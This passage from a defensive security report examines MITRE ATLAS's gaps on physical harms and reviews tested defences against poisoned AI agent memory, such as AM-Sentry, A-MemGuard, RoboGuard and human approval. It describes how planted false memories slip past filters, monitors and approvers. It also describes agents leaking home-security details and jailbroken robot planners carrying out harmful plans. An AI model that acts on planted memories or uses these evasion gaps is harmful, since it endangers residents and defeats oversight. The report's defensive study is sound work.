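The catalogue does cover effects of correct-looking behaviour in other fields. Under Impact, it describes business processes that can look fine after an attacker has altered them for their own benefit. A similar sentence about plans that look correct but rest on a false record would cover both the polisher and the car.

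### What the industrial catalogue adds

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, with separate sections for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems (the computers that run plants such as waterworks and factories). The industrial section lists loss of safety and damage to property among the effects of an attack, so a burst boiler would have a more precise label there than ATLAS's User Harm.

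ATT&CK draws on more real attacks than ATLAS does. The April page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 178 attacker groups and 59 campaigns across ATT&CK's sections. The October page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds campaigns against US water utilities, along with new industrial techniques for running commands and controlling compromised systems. Attacks on water utilities are a concern mainly because of their physical effects, which a catalogue limited to computers would leave out.

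An analyst can use ATLAS to describe the planted text and ATT&CK to describe the physical damage, but has to connect the two unaided. Many ATLAS entries cross-reference ATT&CK, but in the tactics, techniques and mitigations of ATLAS version 2026.07, all of these references lead to entries outside ATT&CK's industrial section. For instance, the reference for the Impact tactic leads to the company-network version.

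The industrial entries are also set in plants, which have operators, engineers and usually a dedicated control network, while the boiler in the Gemini demonstration took an ordinary command from a service its owner had authorised. Property damage means much the same in a flat as in a factory, but advice written for a factory's control network may be of little use to someone with a robot vacuum cleaner and a rented language model.

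The links from ATLAS to D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, also have gaps. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve. Its page for *AI Agent Context Poisoning* repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no such objects, and has an invitation for readers to contribute some.

### Whether ATLAS needs entries for robots

In their robot threat model, Nagaraja and colleagues followed attacks through to a robot's motion by combining three existing catalogues, without needing a catalogue of robot attacks. This is good evidence that existing catalogues can be enough for some purposes.

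This worked because the team had a diagram of the robot. The catalogues listed possible attacks at each crossing of a trust boundary, and the diagram showed how one crossing led to the next. An engineer who knows the robot can do the same, and will probably gain little from the addition of "motion can be dangerous" to a catalogue.

Adding a separate entry for each type of machine would also make ATLAS harder to keep consistent. Planting a false note in the memory of a drone, a car or a kitchen robot involves much the same technique. ATLAS entries already overlap enough that one poisoned manual can fit under two techniques with different maturity labels, and separate entries for each machine would make such conflicts more common.

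But people who use the catalogue to compile incidents need labels they can count, because they can't redraw the data flow of every system. If ATLAS puts device commands under the same label as emails and database queries, these users can't tell from the labels whether physical cases are becoming more frequent. People who decide what to test may also treat the list of techniques as a complete list of what can go wrong, even if MITRE never meant it to be.

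MITRE already has separate entries for tool calls with different effects. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers agents that send data to an attacker, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers agents that delete data. MITRE labels both Realized. An entry for physical effects through an agent's tools would follow the same pattern, and the Gemini attack would support labeling it Demonstrated.

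Physical safety seems to be within the catalogue's scope. In July 2026, MITRE added advice that red-teaming exercises should evaluate safety, among other things, and account for physical attack paths. The gap in coverage of robot motion may be partly due to who has contributed. Five of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank are banks, and most of the others sell software, security or communications services. Siemens makes industrial equipment, but none of the 16 mainly makes robots or cars. The new submission process could change this, since it lets anyone propose an entry.

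The better case is for a small addition to ATLAS, made up of one technique for physical effects, a separate category of harm for injury and property damage, and cross-references to the industrial section of ATT&CK. These would fill the empty row in the Gemini table and would apply to a boiler, a drone or a robot arm. Analysts could keep using the current entries for the planted text.

An entry specifically for robots with poisoned memories would be premature. Even the lowest label, Feasible, requires that the technique has worked in research, and no published robot trial seems to have tested the whole path from poisoned memory to motion across sessions. Until one does, MITRE could use a general entry for physical effects to record what has happened to devices without implying that the whole path has been shown.

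## How well tested defences work, from memory records to motion limits

The ATLAS defence Memory Hardening (M0031) covers the notes an agent keeps between sessions, but its entry gives advice and no test results. Researchers have tested other defences, which screen a statement before the agent saves it, compare memories after a search, or check the finished plan. The trials below used office assistants, question-answering agents and a robot with hostile users. None planted a false memory in a robot, so their results are only indirect evidence for that case.

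### Controls on the memory store

MITRE's entry begins with access control, in which the system authenticates each memory operation and confines it to the right user, agent and session. This would stop an outsider from editing a household robot's notes, but it would not stop the robot's own agent from saving a false statement it read in an email, because the agent has permission to write.

Provenance is a record of where each memory came from. If the note about the empty study were labelled "from an email, sender unknown", the agent or its owner could give it less weight. The label doesn't show whether the note is true, and it helps only if the agent keeps it when summarising or rewriting its memory.

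MITRE also advises quarantining suspicious records or rolling memory back to a known good version. A quarantined record stays in the system, but searches cannot return it until someone has checked it. Rollback is cruder because it also erases true records. If a false note arrived on Monday and the owner found it on Friday, restoring Sunday's version would erase everything true the robot had learned that week. But it would also remove any later records based on the note, which the owner might miss if they deleted only the original.

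The entry recommends limiting how large memory can grow and how often it can change, and monitoring for unusual patterns, such as an agent that repeatedly updates its own notes. The monitoring has to cover more than one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that planting a memory looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

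### Screening a statement before the agent saves it

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a defence called AM-Sentry on an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. They used five memory systems and four models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent first built a memory from 32 events in an invented working week. The attacker then sent a message, and the team checked whether the agent saved the hostile content and later acted on it. The team ran each of the 16 scenarios five times. Without a defence, the agents saved the content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of cases after retrieval.

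The team wrote each message in two versions, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught neither version. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the versions with orders but only 6% of those without. MPBench's detectors had a similar weakness. The main results below are for the versions without orders, which are more like the note about the empty study.

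AM-Sentry can apply one of three policies before the agent saves anything. In each, a language model judges the proposed memory.

| Policy | What the judging model assesses | Hostile content saved |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Whether the memory might be useful later | About 80% with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT and nearly all with Gemini |
| Four scores | Origin, trust, type of content and usefulness | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at best with GPT, little change with DeepSeek |
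| Checklist | Seven points, including possible harm, source and conflict with other memories | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama |

Only the checklist made a large difference, and it needed a capable model; Llama struggled with the checklist's format. Under the usefulness policy, Llama blocked genuine memories along with hostile ones. The trust-score defence that Sunil and colleagues tested either rejected every entry or accepted mostly poisoned ones, depending on the judging model.

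AM-Sentry can also use a model to screen memories after a search, dropping any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, give orders from an untrusted source or make outside claims that nobody can verify. With the checklist and the screen together, the whole attack succeeded in under 12% of cases on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and in 20% with Llama. The 60% figure for undefended agents counts only cases where the agent had retrieved the memory, so the true improvement is somewhat smaller than the difference between the figures.

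The defences made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues asked the agents to recall events and carry out tasks from the working week, including some in which a deadline or meeting had changed. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With the A-Mem memory system, the checklist or the retrieval screen lowered F1 by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, and the agents still chose the right tools. ExpeL, which stores records of successful tasks instead of facts, lost more as the policies became stricter.

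Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, and they chose the weights in its scoring rules by intuition. The checklist ranks sources as the user, colleagues, clients and outsiders, which leaves no obvious place for a notice that a household robot has read on a kitchen counter. It also marks down new memories that contradict old ones, so it would penalise a true update that someone has started working in a room that used to be empty. The office agents coped with changed deadlines, but a robot's wrong guess about whether a room is occupied could matter more than a missed meeting.

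### Repairing a poisoned memory

If a false memory gets past the screening, someone has to remove it without damaging the rest of the store. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can do this when asked. Their benchmark, *MemSecBench*, has 310 cases from programming, science, office work and daily life. They ran every case on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model, without adding a defence.

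Averaged over the 24 combinations, the hostile content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, adopted it in 53.7% and caused the intended consequence in 50.3%. All four figures are shares of all cases, so the largest drop was between recall and adoption.

For the repair test, the team asked the agent to clean up a copy of each successfully poisoned memory. The request used the same neutral wording each time and did not identify the false entry. A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised that entry and kept all the genuine memories named on a list it could not see.

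The agents dealt with the false entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in about 30% of cases they also lost something genuine. They removed the poison and kept everything genuine in only 56.1%. An office assistant might forget a preference this way, but a robot might lose its only note about a loose stair or a resident's allergy, so a failed memory repair could create a new hazard.

The table shows the results with GPT-5.5 and how much they depended on the surrounding software.

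| Memory system | Whole attack succeeded, OpenClaw | Repaired, OpenClaw | Whole attack succeeded, Hermes | Repaired, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 57.1% | 87.5% | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 43.5% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with entity links | 41.0% | 86.7% | 59.4% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 53.5% | 93.3% | 46.8% | 24.0% |

With the same model, A-MEM had the worst repair rate in Hermes and the best in the other agent program. A buyer therefore can't judge safety from the choice of memory system alone. In Hermes, A-MEM was also the hardest to attack, so resistance to poisoning does not imply easy recovery.

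In one smart-home case, the attacker plants a rule that the agent should share device faults, lock and camera details, and an overview of the home network with an after-sales group without asking again. The agent later sent the information to a simulated outside service in all four configurations that the team examined closely. This privacy leak could help a burglar, but no device moved.

Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and used a language model to judge most stages. The model's judgments matched one human annotator's on 90.6% of 500 sampled records and another's on 91.8%. Small differences between combinations may therefore not mean much, but the gap between 93% and 24% is too large to result from single runs or judging errors.

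### Comparing memories after a search

A false memory can look harmless by itself and cause trouble only when a particular request comes up. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks memories when they are used, by comparing the reasoning that each one leads to.

Suppose the household robot retrieves four memories before deciding where to polish. Three record weekday afternoons when it found someone in the study and went elsewhere. The fourth is the false note that the study is empty. The model reasons from each memory separately, and the system turns each line of reasoning into a short chain of things and relations, $\rho_i$. It then gives each chain a score for how far it departs from the whole set $P$, and keeps a memory $m_i$ only if the score does not exceed a threshold $\tau$:

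$$m_i \text{ is kept if } S_{\text{div}}(\rho_i, P) \le \tau$$

Here the false note leads the agent into the study while the other three lead it away, so the system drops the false note. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with past lessons and has the agent revise the plan if it resembles one of them.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. They used AgentPoison against health-records and question-answering agents, and a MINJA-style attack for exam questions. The table shows the effect on the final result.

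| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% in all four set-ups | 6.4–36.2% |
| General questions | 28.2–53.8% | 18.0–42.9% |
| Exam questions | 66.3% and 66.7% | 23.3% and 25.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 95%, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* repeats it. That figure fits the retrieval stage on health records, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but not the final results. The improvement for general questions was modest. With the defence in place, accuracy on ordinary health-record queries fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one set-up and rose slightly in another.

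Retrieving more memories helped this defence because the system compares them, though each one needs its own round of reasoning. In one health-records test, raising the number retrieved from two to eight cut the attack's final success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%. In the re-test of MINJA, where the system did not compare records, retrieving more of them made the attack more successful.

Torres and colleagues object that A-MemGuard does not suit memories made up of facts, because facts provide no comparable lines of reasoning. This is partly right. A model can reason from any memory, including a plain fact, and the method did reduce attacks on question answering. But comparing the reasoning is informative only if several memories bear on the same question. A note about the study and a note about the charging dock will lead to different reasoning even if both are true. If a robot has only one record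 of what a bottle contains, it has nothing to compare that record with. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026) skips the check when there is only one record.

The method also assumes that most memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method works against attacks that add few entries but fails when consistent false entries become the majority, since the true record then looks like the exception. Comparing records also can't help when every retrieved record is poisoned, as in most scenes of the AgentPoison driving test. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das propose checking the records' metadata as well as their content, because coordinated entries can leave a pattern in the metadata.

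### Checking the robot's plan against formal rules

A robot can also have a safety check that does not read the planner's memory. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RoboGuard, which sits between the planning language model and the robot.

The designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, reads these rules together with a current map of places and objects. It translates them into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. If the map shows a person in the study, for example, one rule might become

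$$\phi^{(1)} = \mathbf{G}\, \neg\, \text{goto}(\text{study})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". RoboGuard joins all the rules into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$, and runs the proposed plan through a small state machine built from it. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does satisfy it. This second step comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only the rules as the model has written them. If the model leaves out a rule, RoboGuard will pass a dangerous plan.

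The team tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person and knocking a shelf onto someone. In simulation, the team tried 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of environment. It then tried 35 harmful requests, of two kinds, on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot.

| Test | Request | Unsafe plans carried out, no guard | With RoboGuard |
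|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation | Harmful request in a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation | Automatically generated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation | Jailbreak adapted to RoboGuard | Not applicable | 2.5–5.2% |
| Physical robot | Plain harmful request | 0% | 0% |
| Physical robot | Automatically generated jailbreak | 100% | 0% |

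The robot still completed every safe task. The 5.2% figure is for an attacker who could see inside both the guard and the map, a stronger test than the one used on AM-Sentry. In one set of tests, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the separate model had to write the rules without reasoning step by step.

These results are encouraging for poisoned memory because a false note that misleads the planner does not automatically reach the guard. If the planner's notes list the study as empty but the guard's map shows a person there, the guard can still block the plan. This protection disappears if both use the same false record. Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard needs accurate information about its surroundings and that badly compromised information would cause safety failures.

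Their physical trial shows the same dependence without any poisoning. When they asked the robot to find and hit a person, its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. RoboGuard added a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had detected one. Allowing the robot to explore was reasonable because exploring was harmless, but the rule would not have protected a person the sensors missed.

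The trial also used requests with an openly harmful goal. A plan built on a false premise may have a helpful goal and ordinary steps, and nobody has measured how often RoboGuard would stop such a plan.

### Control barrier functions

Below the planning level, software can limit a robot's motion directly. In their survey of safety in embodied AI, Feng and colleagues recommend combining such limits with hardware safeguards, and name control barrier functions as a way to keep a robot's actions within bounds.

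A control barrier function, $h(x)$, turns the robot's state $x$ into a number that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. At each moment, the controller accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided that the model of its motion is correct and it can always carry out a permitted command.

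Take a robot driving straight towards a wall at speed $v$. Its distance from the wall is $d$, and the designer wants it to stay at least 0.5 metres away, so $h = d - 0.5$. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, which means $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 2 metres per second at 4.5 metres from the wall, 1 at 2.5 metres, 0.5 at 1.5 metres and zero at 0.5 metres. If the planner commands 1 metre per second, the controller does not change the command until the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall. It then slows the robot, which is about 1.24 metres from the wall two seconds after that point and 0.60 metres from it after six seconds.

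The example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot needs room to brake, so engineers include its stopping distance in $h$. They also have to allow for moving obstacles. If a person walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, the speed limit falls by the same amount, and at a distance of 1.5 metres the robot would have to back away at 0.3 metres per second.

This calculation does not use the planner's reasons. If a false note leads the agent to treat a corridor as empty, the distance sensor still detects a person standing there and the robot still slows. This kind of barrier guards directly against collisions caused by poisoned memory, as long as the sensor works and the distance does not come from the memory.

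It does not prevent a harmful action that involves only permitted motion. Suppose a false note says that a blue bottle of cleaning fluid contains drinking water, and a resident asks for a glass of water. The robot drives slowly to the cupboard, keeps its distance from everyone, pours from the bottle and hands over the glass gently. $h$ never falls below zero, because it measures distance and the danger is the cleaning fluid. Limits on force and speed would not prevent the harm either.

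RoboGuard might catch this if its map listed the bottle as cleaning fluid. But if the map's label came from the same note, RoboGuard would treat the action as serving water. Designers can write barriers for other quantities, such as the temperature of a boiler, but each barrier covers only a danger that someone has anticipated and the system can measure. For example, a temperature limit would keep a boiler from overheating, but the boiler could still run all week in an empty house.

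### Human approval

MITRE's ATLAS recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them (M0029). To keep the work manageable, MITRE suggests little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers, from different organisations, for tasks with serious consequences. A related entry (M0030) advises blocking automatic tool calls, or asking the user to confirm them, once untrusted data has entered the model's context. It suggests always asking the user to confirm high-consequence actions.

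Persistent memory weakens the rule about untrusted data. When the agent reads a false note planted in an earlier session, the email or document that planted it may no longer be present, so the note looks like one of the agent's own records. The rule would still apply if the note carried a label showing its source, so this defence depends on keeping that label between sessions.

Human approval works best against plans that look wrong. A resident asked "Break the egg and the mug?" would probably refuse. "Pour Anna a glass of water from the blue bottle?" looks harmless, and the request becomes more convincing if the robot adds that its notes list the contents as drinking water. An approver who knows only what the agent knows is no more likely than the agent to notice if those notes are false.

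Adding approvers does not solve this. As an invented example, suppose that a quarter of the unsafe plans look wrong on the screen and an approver catches 90% of those, but the other three quarters look normal and get through. One approver would stop 22.5% of the unsafe plans. A second approver who looked at the same screen and made mistakes independently would raise the total only to 24.75%:

$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.1^2) = 0.2475$$

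An approver with information from outside the memory would do much better. Someone sitting in the study knows that it is occupied, and a remote user could look at a live camera image. For the bottle, the approver would need to read its original label or ask whoever filled it. A useful approval screen would show the memory behind the plan, its source and date, and current evidence that doesn't come from the memory. The approver would also need enough time to review it, which is hard when a robot asks for approval dozens of times a day.

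MITRE cites no measurements of how often people catch plans based on false memories. The closest evidence is the code review in the contextual-backdoor study, where programmers noticed poisoned programs only if they could read all the code. The study did not test people approving a household robot's requests, but an approver who sees only the request also can't see the false memory behind it.
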